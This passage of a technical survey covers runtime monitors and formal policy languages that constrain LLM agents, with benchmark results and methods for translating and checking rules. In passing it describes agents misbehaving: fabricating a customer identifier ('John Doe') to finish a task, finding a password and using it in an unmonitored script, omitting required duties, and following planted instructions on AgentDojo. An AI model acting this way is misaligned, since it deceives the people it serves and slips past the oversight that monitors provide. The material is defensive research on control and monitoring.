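The first line requires an approval for the same table before any deletion, so an approval for a test table can't cover a customer table. "True" means there is no further condition. The approval has to appear in the trace as a tool call, so the researchers added a tool for their tests that only records the customer's consent.

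Before each call, Agent-C uses an SMT solver to check whether the trace with that call added could still continue without breaking any rule. An approved deletion passes this check because an alert could still follow. If the model tries to finish without sending the alert, the check fails and the run ends in an error state. Agent-C can detect that the alert is missing, but it can't make the model send it. Its guarantee for complete runs covers only those that end normally.

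R3 works less well as a fallback. If an unapproved deletion got into the trace, for example because developers had loaded the log of an earlier run, no continuation could satisfy the first rule. Under its definition of compliance, Agent-C would then reject every later call, including the alert. The plain LTL formula G ¬del has the same defect.

The rules also don't cover accidental deletions. Only "Before" rules can refer to what an earlier tool call returned, so a developer can't write "after any tool result that reports lost records, send an alert". If a faulty listing tool deletes a table, R3 never applies.

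Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. "Utility" here is the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy:

| Model | Tasks | Runs that obeyed the policy without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
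| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Every run with Agent-C obeyed the policy, as one should expect when a monitor enforces the same policy that the researchers use for scoring. The utility figures are therefore more informative. The weakest model in the table gained the most, roughly doubling its utility.

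The researchers also wrote 17 tasks per domain in which the customer wants something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the retail runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

Part of the gain in utility may come from how Agent-C corrects mistakes. With an open-weight model, it can discard a forbidden call and continue generating from the point where the call began, but with commercial models it has to send the whole prompt again. On Qwen3-8B, continuing from that point solved 42.1% of the retail tasks, while resending the prompt solved 36.5%. Checking also takes time. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds on ordinary tasks with Agent-C and 333 without it.

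### Duties, waivers and priorities in AgenticRei

AgenticRei uses Rei, a policy language based on deontic logic. Rei has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and waivers (called dispensations), and it lets developers give one rule priority over another. R1 becomes a prohibition on deletion. R4 becomes a permission, with priority over R1, for agents that present an approval from an authority named in the policy. R2 becomes a permission to send an alert if the request comes with a record of a deletion, and the default denies all other alerts.

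Rei therefore keeps R1 and R4 separate, which Cedar's fixed order doesn't allow. This helps when different people are responsible for the two rules, for example when the company issues the ban and a project team the exception. The priority is part of the policy, so an auditor can see who was entitled to override whom.

A waiver cancels a duty, whereas an exception like R4 lifts a ban. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of an agent that may make a high-value payment only with approval from the treasury, and must then file a report with the US authorities within 15 days. A waiver removes the duty to report if the other party is legally exempt. The data agent's developers could use a waiver to cancel the alert when the approval states that the company wants the records gone.

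Rei can express R3 only in a form that is almost the reverse of what was intended. A developer attaches a duty to a permission, and the engine returns the duty together with the verdict "permit". If the developer attaches the alert to R4's permission, the policy requires an alert after every approved deletion, which the company probably doesn't want. When an agent asks to delete records without approval, the verdict is "prohibit", which carries no duty. This design makes sense when the deletion is blocked, because there is nothing to report. But if an unapproved deletion happens anyway, the policy doesn't require an alert.

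None of the paper's examples attaches a duty to a violation, and the architecture it describes has no direct way to do so. Two approaches could partly substitute. First, AgenticRei registers each duty with a deadline and runs an escalation procedure if the agent misses the deadline. This procedure responds to a violation, but it runs outside the policy, so Rei's waivers and priorities don't apply to it. Second, the application could report an unapproved deletion as a fact, and the policy could attach the alert to whatever permitted action the agent takes next, but an agent that took no further action would have no duty to send the alert.

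The evidence for AgenticRei is thin. The paper presents a prototype with five example policies and latency measurements on a single machine. The prototype simulates credential checks by matching the issuer's name. The paper reports no trials of agents carrying out tasks, so it shows that an engine can evaluate such policies quickly but not that agents fulfil their duties. Since a duty reaches the agent as text in a tool result, an agent could ignore it as easily as a rule in its prompt.

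### Why fallback rules still matter

If a monitor blocked every unapproved deletion, R3, read as a fallback, would be vacuous, meaning that the agent would satisfy it only because its condition never came true. Developers might conclude that they can drop fallback rules once they have a good monitor.

A runtime monitor can block an action but not a failure to act. Suppose an agent must log each access to a regulated dataset within 60 seconds. If the agent logs nothing, there is no call to intercept. The monitor needs a clock to detect the missed deadline, and another rule must specify what happens next, such as suspending the agent's access or telling its supervisor.

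Harm can also happen outside the monitored channel. A tool may have side effects that its description doesn't mention, or an agent may find a password and use it in a script the monitor doesn't inspect. The monitor may also rely on false information. For example, it may allow a deletion on Monday because of an approval that a manager discovers on Tuesday was forged. Someone then has to respond to the unapproved deletion.

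Agents often omit required actions. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined runs on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether an agent's code works and whether it is secure. Among GLM-5.3 runs that produced working code, 56.9% contained an unfulfilled duty and 30.0% contained a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.6% and 33.5%. A language model assigned these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In one case, an agent added a "remember me" option to a website but never made the server reject expired sessions, so old login cookies kept working.

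The same researchers then built ObligationBench to test whether models can notice such omissions. It contains 240 records of agents' runs on programming and command-line tasks. Half of the runs end with unfulfilled duties, 339 in total. Two software engineers checked the labels. The best of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49.0% of the unfulfilled duties. No model gave a complete and correct list for more than 10.0% of the runs with unfulfilled duties. The three models designed as safety guards did worse than most of the general-purpose models, finding at most 5.6% of the duties.

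The models in ObligationBench did worse when a duty arose early in a run. Averaged over five models, they found 42.8% of the duties when at most four actions followed the first duty, and 25.5% when more than sixteen did. A monitor with a written rule doesn't have this problem. If a rule requires an agent to delete any unencrypted copy of a backup before it finishes, the monitor can record the duty when the copy appears and still have the record a hundred steps later. But somebody has to think of the rule first, whereas the models had to infer the duties from context.

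Most of these duties follow from permitted actions, so they resemble AgenticRei's duties more than they resemble R3. A list of open duties can still be useful at the end of a run. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to produce such a list and gave the list to a coding agent when the agent first tried to stop. The share of SusVibes tasks that the agent completed securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%.

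A verifier can also check duties before the agent acts. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan in a small formal language, and a verifier checks the plan against the rules. One rule, which has the same form as R3, requires the agent to confirm each file write by reading the file back. The verifier rejects any plan that can finish successfully without this step, and a runtime monitor checks for outstanding duties when the agent finishes. Plans can branch on tool results, so a developer could require a branch for missing records.

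### What blocking does to the task

An agent blocked from doing a task in a forbidden way may not find a permitted way to do it. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents finish their tasks without breaking a rule. They ran two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench 2,970 times in total. In some runs, the same model also served as a verifier that read each proposed action and could reject it.

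The study's best-known result is that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, while agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. It would be easy to conclude that blocking ruined the agents' work, but the figures for runs without a verifier don't support this:

| Model | Tasks | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with policy | Unsafe success, no verifier | Unsafe success, verifier with policy |
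|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Safe success was just as rare without the verifier, which converted almost none of the unsafe successes into safe ones. The 94% comes from a single setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. An audit found invented identifiers in 93.7% of runs there, so the verifier must have missed most of them. In one run, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 instead. The lookup succeeded, and the agent completed the task.

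Sah and colleagues point out that a verifier that only reads text has trouble telling whether an identifier is genuine. They recommend a program that rejects any identifier the agent did not get from an earlier tool result. Verification multiplied the number of tokens per run by 2.0 to 2.8, which is the "verifier tax" of the title. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the 94% and 5% finding as very low because it comes from this one study.

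Monitors with formal rules and stronger models did much better. Palumbo and colleagues ran τ²-bench with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Blocking a call can help in customer service because a call that breaks company policy is usually also a mistake in the task.

Rules against data theft reduced task completion more. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions, FORGE cut the attackers' success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks that agents completed without attacks also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. Rules that track influence can block harmless actions, such as sending an email that may depend on an untrusted document, even though such emails usually contain no attack.

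When SOTERIA's monitor blocks a call, the agent can look at the remaining steps of its plan and choose another route. He and colleagues tested it on 207 tasks: 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. No run broke a rule with any of the four models. The share of tasks completed without a violation was between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, from 46.5% to 90.4%.

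As with Agent-C, the perfect record comes partly from scoring runs by the rules the system enforces. The researchers also corrected some of those rules and added missing ones while checking the results. On airline tasks, unverified plans gave success rates of 44% with GPT-5.4-mini and 32% with Gemini 3 Flash. Verifying the plans and building them from reusable parts raised these to 50% and 38%, and adding the monitor raised them to 60% and 62%. Much of the improvement came from the monitor, although the researchers didn't test it without a plan.

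SOTERIA raised the cost of the airline tasks with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80 per task because the agent writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, one plan per task was enough, and the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

Opus also completed fewer Toolathlon tasks with SOTERIA (18.6%) than without any enforcement (30.2%). However, all of its completions with SOTERIA followed the rules, whereas without enforcement it completed only 11.6% of tasks without breaking a rule. How much the lost completions matter depends on which rules those runs broke. Some violations are harmless, such as failing to read back a file that was written correctly.

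## Translating written policies into formal rules

Most companies write their policies in English, so someone has to translate them into formal rules before a monitor can enforce them. Language models can do much of the translation. The result usually has valid syntax, but confirming that it means the same as the original policy is harder.

### Where the 24.8% figure comes from

Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, were semantically correct on one benchmark. Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, first posted in July 2024), which pairs 145,918 English descriptions with correct PDDL files and uses a program to check whether a model's file describes the same problem as the correct one. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a solvable problem,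 but only 24.8% described the right problem. Gemma 2 27B, a small open model that the researchers had trained on the task, scored 34.2%.

These models are more than two years old, and many of their errors were mechanical. For example, they repeatedly declared object types in puzzles that have none, an error that a simple check against the puzzle's definition would catch. The descriptions also contain only a starting state and a goal, with no duties or exceptions. The figures are therefore weak evidence about how well current models translate conditional rules.

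*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses 90 goals written by a company's employees, half of which PDDL can't express. Policy translators face the same difficulty. Cedar can't express R3, so a model asked to translate R3 into Cedar should report that. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) covers six planning domains but can check for equivalent meaning in only three.

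### A translation pipeline in seven steps

Palumbo and colleagues built a pipeline that translates English policies into Datalog for their monitor, FORGE. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe one that writes Cedar policies. Together they cover seven steps, shown here for the data agent's ban on unapproved deletions:

1. **Split the policy into clauses.** A language model rewrites the policy as numbered requirements with one condition each, such as "1. The agent must not delete production records without signed approval."
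2. **Fix a vocabulary.** Mondl and colleagues generate a list of permitted names and data types directly from the tool definitions. Palumbo and colleagues also check assumptions against recorded runs. If a rule looks for messages labelled "manager" and the software uses another label, the rule never applies and no error appears.
3. **Generate rules.** The model writes `Deny(a) :- Delete(a), not HasApproval(a).` and labels it "clause 1". A program then looks for clauses without rules and rules without clauses.
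4. **Check types.** Cedar's own tools find syntax errors, unknown names, conflicting rules and rules that can never apply. The model gets up to three attempts to correct them.
5. **Translate back.** A model receives the rule and its clause number, but not the clause, and describes the rule in English. If it saw the clause, it might read an ambiguous rule as the author intended.
6. **Compare.** Any difference between the description and the clause may indicate an error.
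7. **Test on traces.** Palumbo and colleagues run the agent without enforcement. At each decision, they compare the formal policy's verdict with that of a language model that has read the English policy and the conversation. They revise the rules until the two agree, or until they conclude that the judge was wrong.

Mondl and colleagues use a language model to judge whether the rules match the policy, in place of steps 5 to 7.

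### What the pipelines achieved

Palumbo and colleagues ran their pipeline five times on the airline policy from τ²-bench. They used ten tasks to build each translation and three others to test it, with five trials per task. Under two of the translated policies, the agent completed all 15 trials, as it did under a policy written by hand. Under the others it completed 14, 13 and 10, for an average of 89.3% across the five policies. An earlier version of the pipeline averaged 85.3%, and with its worst policy, the agent completed 53.3% of trials.

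Seven of the eight failures were on a single task, in which the monitor blocked a legitimate cancellation. In the written policy, the customer's reason for cancelling matters only if the right to cancel comes from travel insurance, one of several possible grounds. The translation's main error was requiring an accepted reason for every cancellation.

All five policies had matched the judge's labels on every recorded decision. The recordings behind the faulty rule contained three attempts to cancel, and the judge had labelled all three as violations. A rule that banned every cancellation would have passed the same test. The translator and the judge were also the same model, so the test couldn't detect a misreading that they shared.

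Mondl and colleagues translated an 88-rule English policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar. Other researchers had already coded 23 of the rules by hand. The Cedar policies blocked 42 of 49 runs with adversarial prompts that had got past the hand-coded rules. They also blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks. Some of the blocks came from rules that a model had copied from the earlier system's code, not from the English policy.

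Mondl and colleagues present these blocks as evidence of broader coverage but don't test whether each block was correct. On the ordinary tasks, the policies blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. A translation that banned all changes would have blocked all 86. The rules may have been right each time, but either a thorough translation or an overly strict one could produce such a high block rate.

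### Four mistakes with conditional rules

The table shows four ways to mistranslate the data agent's rules. The first three rows use violation formulas, which are true of traces that break a rule, and "appr" is true while an approval is in force. The last row uses Datalog.

| Mistake | Wrong | Right | Trace that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if" read as "if" (R2) | F(del ∧ ¬F alert) | ¬del U (alert ∧ ¬del) | List, alert: the wrong formula misses the violation |
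| Exception encoded as a fallback (R4) | F del, and F(del ∧ ¬F appr) | F(del ∧ ¬appr) | Approve, delete, alert: the first wrong formula reports a violation |
| Fallback triggered by the act (R3, if meant for unapproved deletions) | F(del ∧ ¬F alert) | F(del ∧ ¬appr ∧ ¬F alert) | Approve, delete, report: the wrong formula reports a violation |
| Missing default (R1) | `Allow(a) :- Delete(a), HasApproval(a).` | `Deny(a) :- Delete(a), not HasApproval(a).` | Delete without approval: the call goes through if the monitor allows by default |

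The first mistake can happen if the policy states R2 as "send an alert only if you have deleted records". Reading "only if" as "if" turns R2 into R3, so the translated policy contains R3 twice and doesn't ban false alerts.

In the second row, the translator treats approval as a way to make up for a deletion, so an agent that deletes first and gets approval afterward breaks the ban but satisfies the supposed fallback.

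The third mistake creates a duty to send an alert even after an approved deletion.

Back-translation can reveal the first three mistakes but may miss the fourth, because the Allow rule translates R4 accurately and the problem is what the monitor does when no rule applies. The search for clauses without rules will also miss the gap if the translator has labelled the Allow rule as covering both R1 and R4.

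Recorded runs may not expose these mistakes. A well-behaved agent never sends a false alert or deletes records without approval, so its runs can't expose the first or fourth. Only runs with an approved deletion can expose the second and third, and those may be rare. Developers should therefore write short test traces themselves, including some that the policy ought to allow.

In the airline error, the translation turned a sufficient condition into a necessary one, the reverse of the first mistake. Suppose the company also lets the data agent delete records whose retention period has expired. A translator might still write a rule that requires approval for every deletion. A trace with an unapproved deletion of expired records exposes this error, because the monitor should allow that deletion.

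### Using a solver to find disagreements

A solver can construct traces that no agent has produced. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses one to compare two encodings that a language model generates separately from the same part of a manual. The first is a list of checks for a particular task, such as "this call must come before that one". The second is a world model, which specifies what must be true before each tool is called and what changes afterwards.

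An SMT solver then looks for two kinds of trace:

- A trace that passes all the checks but breaks a precondition in the world model. Either the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict.
- A trace that the world model allows but that fails exactly one check. Either that check is too strict or the world model is too weak.

In one example, an agent had to check a company's inventory before assigning a warehouse worker to fetch a monitor. The first version of the checks required both calls but didn't specify their order. The solver returned a trace in which the agent assigned the worker first. The world model didn't allow this, and a language model added the missing order to the checks. Similarly, if the data agent's checks required an approval and a deletion in any order, the solver could return "delete, approve".

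A translator can also misread a conditional by choosing the wrong operator in the language for writing checks. The check `after(alert, delete)` means that any alert must come after a deletion, which is R2. It passes if there is no alert. But `follows(alert, delete)` requires both calls to happen, so using it for R3 would produce a check that no agent could pass without deleting records. The second search should catch this mistake, because the world model allows traces without a deletion.

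Anand and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to generate 703 test cases from six manuals, with up to five rounds of repair, and kept 285. They read every case that had passed automatically and found none in which both encodings contained the same invented rule.

This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that either encoding is faithful to the manual. The solver checks only traces of up to 16 calls, so the encodings could still differ on longer ones. The same model wrote both encodings from the same text, so it could have misread an ambiguous sentence the same way twice. If both encodings applied R3 to every deletion when R3 was meant only for unapproved ones, the solver would find no disagreement.

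### What a proof can remove

In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model first writes a formal specification of the policy in Lean. It then writes programs that check the agent's behaviour, along with proofs that these programs match the specification exactly. People therefore only need to compare the specification with the English policy.

On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, an agent running Qwen3-30B scored 83.77% with the proved checkers, 87.70% with Python checkers that people had validated by hand, and 32.17% with no checkers. But a proof can't correct a mistake in the specification. If the specification applies R3 to the wrong deletions, Lean can prove that the checker does too.

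### When the written policy is wrong

Sometimes a formal rule is wrong because the policy it accurately translates is wrong. Bhat and colleagues found that the telecom policy let the agent add "at most 2GB" of data, while the tasks required exactly 2GB. Checkers based on the policy alone raised the agent's score from 32.17% to 42.11%. Adding rules the researchers worked out from a small set of runs raised it to 71.10%.

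Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, distinguish the written policy from the required policy, meaning what the organisation actually wants. An agent can fail because it doesn't follow the written policy, or because it follows the written policy where the two differ. They found three kinds of difference in τ²-bench's customer-service policies:

- **Ambiguous scope.** Travel insurance covers cancellations for "health or weather reasons", but the benchmark expects agents to accept other unforeseen circumstances too.
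- **A missing exception.** Customers may exchange an item only for a different version of the product, but someone who received a broken item should be able to get an identical one.
- **A false dependency.** The policy offers compensation for a delayed flight if the customer complains and wants to change or cancel the booking. The benchmark expects agents to offer it whether or not the customer wants a change.

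If the company wants no alert after an approved deletion, R3 is missing an exception. A faithful translation of R3 reports a violation for "approve, delete, report". When a verdict is unwanted, developers should first check whether it follows from the English rule. If it doesn't, the translation is wrong; otherwise, they need to change the policy before the formula. Back-translation helps find only translation errors, because it compares the formula with the text, not with what the company wants.

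PolicyBank itself doesn't produce formal rules. It keeps structured notes in English on when the agent may use each tool, and a language model revises them after each task using a developer's feedback. Choi and colleagues tested it on new tasks built around the gaps, 21 of them for the airline. These are the success rates for Gemini 3 Pro on the airline tasks:

| What the agent had | Success on tasks with a policy gap |
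|---|---|
| The written policy only | 1% |
| PolicyBank, told only whether it passed or failed | 31% |
| PolicyBank, also told what it should have done | 74% |
| Clarifications written by people | 90% |

The difference between the second and third rows suggests that knowing a verdict is wrong is often not enough to work out which clause to change. Revisions can also overcorrect. After learning to accept more reasons for cancelling an insured flight, the agent allowed a voluntary cancellation it should have refused, and it learned the right boundary only after that second failure.

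Choi and colleagues followed the benchmark's answer key wherever it contradicted the written policy. Other researchers had treated such contradictions as mistakes in the key and corrected it to match the policy. A company whose written rules conflict with its employees' judgement faces the same choice, and a human or machine translating the rules can't make that choice from the text alone.

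## Checking a rule set for contradictions, empty rules and impossible demands

A faithful translation preserves a policy's mistakes, such as two rules that conflict in a situation nobody considered. Programs can find many of these mistakes before an agent runs. Most of the checks answer one of five questions:

| Question | Input | Procedure | Output | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can all the rules hold together? | Rules and assumed facts | Search for a case that satisfies everything | A case, or a list of rules that clash | NP-complete for true-or-false facts, PSPACE-complete for SDL and LTL |
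| Is a rule empty or redundant? | One rule and the rest of the set | The same search, with the rule's condition assumed or the rule negated | A case, or a report that the rule is dead or redundant | One such search per test |
| Does anything unwanted follow? | Rules and a conclusion | Search for a case where the rules hold and the conclusion is false | A proof or a counterexample | One such search; in higher-order logic it may never end |
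| Can the agent comply whatever happens? | Rules, and who controls each event | Search for a strategy that works in every environment | A strategy, or a way to force a violation | Doubly exponential time for LTL |
| Does a given agent comply? | A rule, the agent's policy and a model of its environment | Compute how likely the agent is to satisfy the rule | Yes or no | Polynomial in the number of states |

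An NP-complete problem can take exponential time, but solvers usually settle policies of ordinary size in a fraction of a second.

### Can all the rules hold together?

A set of formulas is satisfiable if some choice of values makes them all true. Testing for satisfiability alone can miss conflicts between conditional rules. For example, "if p then q" and "if p then not q" contradict each other whenever p is true, but the pair is satisfiable because both are true when p is false. Developers therefore have to test whether the rules are satisfiable when p is true.

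Suppose the data agent's developers add R5, a ban on alerts at night. In the input language that most SMT solvers share, the rules look like this, with `=>` for "if ... then" and each rule read as a constraint on a finished run:

```
(declare-const appr Bool)    ; a signed approval is in force
(declare-const del Bool)     ; the agent deletes production records
(declare-const alert Bool)   ; the agent sends the alert
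(declare-const night Bool)   ; it is night
(assert (! (=> del appr) :named R1_R4))
(assert (! (=> (not del) (not alert)) :named R2))
(assert (! (=> del alert) :named R3))
(assert (! (=> night (not alert)) :named R5))
(check-sat)
(check-sat-assuming (del night))
```

The query `check-sat` assumes nothing. The solver answers "sat" and can give an example, such as a daytime run with no approval, no deletion and no alert. The last line assumes a deletion at night, and the solver works out the consequences:

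1. del is true (assumed).
2. appr is true (from 1, by R1 and R4).
3. alert is true (from 1, by R3).
4. night is true (assumed).
5. alert is false (from 4, by R5), which contradicts line 3.

The solver returns "unsat". On request, it can list the rules that cause the contradiction, here R3 and R5. The developers might then exempt data-loss alerts from the ban at night.

If they had assumed only the deletion, the solver could have chosen a daytime run and missed the conflict. Trying every combination of conditions soon becomes slow, since ten conditions have 1,024 combinations. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, have the solver find the combination itself. It looks for what they call a situational conflict, in which a rule applies, nobody has broken any rule yet, and every possible response will break one.

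The rules are written in SLEEC, a language for the social, legal and ethical rules of robots and similar systems. For example, one rule requires a care robot to call the emergency services when a smoke alarm sounds, and another forbids the call when a person is on the floor and hasn't agreed to it. The two rules conflict only when both conditions hold at once.

Eight people, including lawyers, ethicists and engineers, wrote 233 rules for nine systems, and the tool found 62 problems in them, though a later paper from the same group reports 40. Somebody has to understand the tool's report to resolve a conflict, and early reports listed every sensor value at every moment. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) cut more than 80% of those values by showing only the ones that the conflicting rules mention. All four people who tried both versions resolved conflicts faster with the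 new one, although its editor also had auto-completion, which probably helped.

### Is a rule empty or redundant?

To test whether a rule is vacuous, a tool uses a solver to look for a case that meets the rule's condition and complies with every rule in the set. If the solver finds none, the condition can never come true in a compliant run, and the tool reports the rule as vacuous. To test whether a rule is redundant, the tool looks for a case that violates the rule but complies with all the others. If the solver finds none, the other rules already imply this one. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) spells out the redundancy query.

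Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. This rule is redundant if the robot must also signal at once and open the curtains within 20 minutes of signalling. If the robot instead has 40 minutes after signalling, the 30-minute rule is needed.

Both tests give misleading results for fallback rules. Take the version of R3 that requires an alert only after an unapproved deletion:

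| Query | With all the rules | With R1 set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Can an unapproved deletion happen? | No, so the tool reports R3 as dead | Yes, in a run with an alert |
| Can a run break R3 and obey the other rules? | No, so the tool reports R3 as redundant | Yes, in a run with an unapproved deletion and no alert |

The answers in the middle column are correct for agents that never break R1, but a developer who acted on them would remove the only rule about what to do after a violation. The original wording of R3 passes both tests only because approved deletions also trigger it.

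When developers set R1 aside, they also have to set aside any other rule that implies the same ban. The solver's list of conflicting rules shows which ones. Developers should keep the facts about the environment, because if none of the agent's tools can delete anything, even by accident, R3 can never apply.

In SLEEC, the keyword "otherwise" introduces a fallback. An agent that breaks the first duty and then does what follows "otherwise" counts as having fulfilled the whole rule. This keeps the checker from falsely reporting a dead rule, but it also treats a violation as compliance, the same mistake as encoding R3 as an exception. The checker's simplified grammar allows "otherwise" only after a duty to do something, so "otherwise" can't attach R3 to a ban such as R1.

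R1 can also distort other checks. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* recommends fixing conflicts first, because later checks leave out the situations in which rules conflict. Similarly, suppose a developer checks whether records can disappear without an approval or an alert. R1 excludes every unapproved deletion, so the answer is no even if R3 is missing, and the check tests R3 only if R1 is set aside.

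For some policy languages, no program can always tell whether a rule is empty. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves this for policies with two counters that they can increase, decrease and test for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. If counters can only go up, as in "at most ten deletions per run", and the policy otherwise keeps separate records for each table, the problem is decidable and in PSPACE. Palumbo and colleagues warn that checks on Datalog policies aren't always complete when rules are recursive, as they are in the encoding of R2 for their monitor.

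### Does anything unwanted follow?

A theorem prover checks whether a conclusion follows from a rule set by adding the conclusion's negation and looking for a contradiction. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) translates standard deontic logic (SDL) into a form that Hyper, a general-purpose prover, can process. It tests the method on a version of Chisholm's puzzle about theft and punishment.

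Applied to the encoding of R1 to R3 that produced the original contradiction, the method works like this. SDL requires at least one ideal world, so Hyper tries to build one after a deletion has happened:

1. The ideal world has no deletion (R1).
2. It has an alert (R3, because the agent has deleted records in the actual world).
3. It has a deletion or no alert (R2).

Line 3 leaves either a deletion, which contradicts line 1, or no alert, which contradicts line 2. No ideal world is possible, so the set is inconsistent.

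Furbach and colleagues also test whether rules are independent. In the encoding with O(del → alert), Hyper would remove R3, add its negation and find a contradiction, which shows that R3 follows from R1. In the encoding with ¬del → O(¬alert), R2 is redundant under the same test, but only because the test includes the fact that a deletion happened. Developers should therefore include the violation when testing for consistency and leave it out when testing for independence.

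The same method can test whether a rule set implies a wanted conclusion. In another example, one hospital robot can end a patient's life support and a second can delay pain medication. The prover shows that, of four ethical codes, only the one that forbids both actions guarantees the best outcome. This result holds in ideal worlds, where the robots fulfil every duty, and doesn't prove that they will do so.

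*Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning* (Lawniczak, 2025) shows that an inconsistent encoding can imply absurd obligations. It encodes Article 16 of the AI Act's 2021 draft in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with an automatic prover, Sledgehammer, and a counterexample finder, Nitpick. The article requires providers to make their systems comply, and to inform the authorities if a system doesn't. Using standard deontic logic (SDL), Sledgehammer proved that the provider must inform the authorities, that it must not, and that the AI system ought to kill everyone.

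Lawniczak had first encoded the same example in Carmo and Jones's logic and got the results that Lawniczak and Benzmüller also report. The rules are consistent, and they imply a duty to inform but no duty to kill. However, Nitpick labelled its counterexample to the duty to kill "quasi genuine", meaning that it might contradict an axiom the search left out. A model or counterexample also applies only to the rule set being checked, not to others in the same logic. Separate work, such as Kjos-Hanssen's Lean-checked proofs about Carmo and Jones's conditions, found the flaws in the logic itself.

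Lawniczak tested exceptions with a pair of cases that differ in a single fact. In both, the police use the same biometric system to search for someone, but the use is strictly necessary in only one. Sledgehammer proved that the unnecessary use is forbidden, and Nitpick found a counterexample to the claim that the necessary use is forbidden. Such a pair tests both the rule and its exception, and developers could test R1 and R4 the same way, with and without an approval. However, Lawniczak had to list every exception by hand, and suggests a logic with defeasible rules for future work.

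Isabelle's logic is so expressive that no procedure can settle every question in it. If Sledgehammer finds no proof, the conclusion may still follow, so developers need a counterexample to rule it out. Nitpick, which searches for counterexamples, ran out of time on the same article when Lawniczak added agents to the logic to specify who holds each duty.

People can also use proof assistants to verify a policy for runs of any length, whereas Anand and colleagues' solver stopped at 16 calls. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) write security policies for coding agents in Lean, so the monitor enforces the same text that they use in proofs. They can then prove, for example, that the policy never allows network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. Such proofs usually cover runs of any length by showing that the property holds at the start and that every permitted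 action preserves it.

### Can the agent comply whatever happens?

A satisfiable rule set has at least one compliant run, but that run may depend on what the environment happens to do. A rule set is realizable if the agent has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does. Realizability checking models this as a game in which the environment controls some events and the agent controls others.

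Suppose an alert reaches the recovery team only if the agent sends it while the alert service is working. R3 is satisfiable because the solver can pick a run in which the service works. R1 to R3 are also realizable together when the agent alone can delete records, but only because the agent can choose never to delete any, in which case R3 never applies.

Now suppose that a faulty listing tool sometimes deletes records. No strategy can guarantee R1 any longer, so the developers set it aside and ask about R3 alone:

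| What R3 requires after a deletion | Realizable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The alert must eventually arrive | No | The service may stay down forever |
| The agent must eventually send the alert | Yes | The agent can always send it |
| The alert must eventually arrive, assuming that the service always comes back | Yes | The agent can resend the alert at every step |
| The alert must arrive within three steps, on the same assumption | No | The service may stay down for the first three steps |

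A company that needs the alert to arrive quickly could add another fallback, such as phoning the database administrator if nobody has confirmed the alert after three steps. If the agent can shut the service down, it can satisfy the third version by making the assumption about the service false.

Realizability is much harder to check than satisfiability. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that checking it for LTL can take doubly exponential time. Developers can limit the computation by checking each fallback separately, with only the events it mentions.

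In an uncertain environment, even a sensible ban may be unrealizable. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a drone that carries biohazardous material in strong wind and has to avoid a playground. It can do so with a probability of at most 0.998. The researchers therefore state the duty as a minimum probability, which they say people should set using a risk analysis.

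### Can the agent still do its job?

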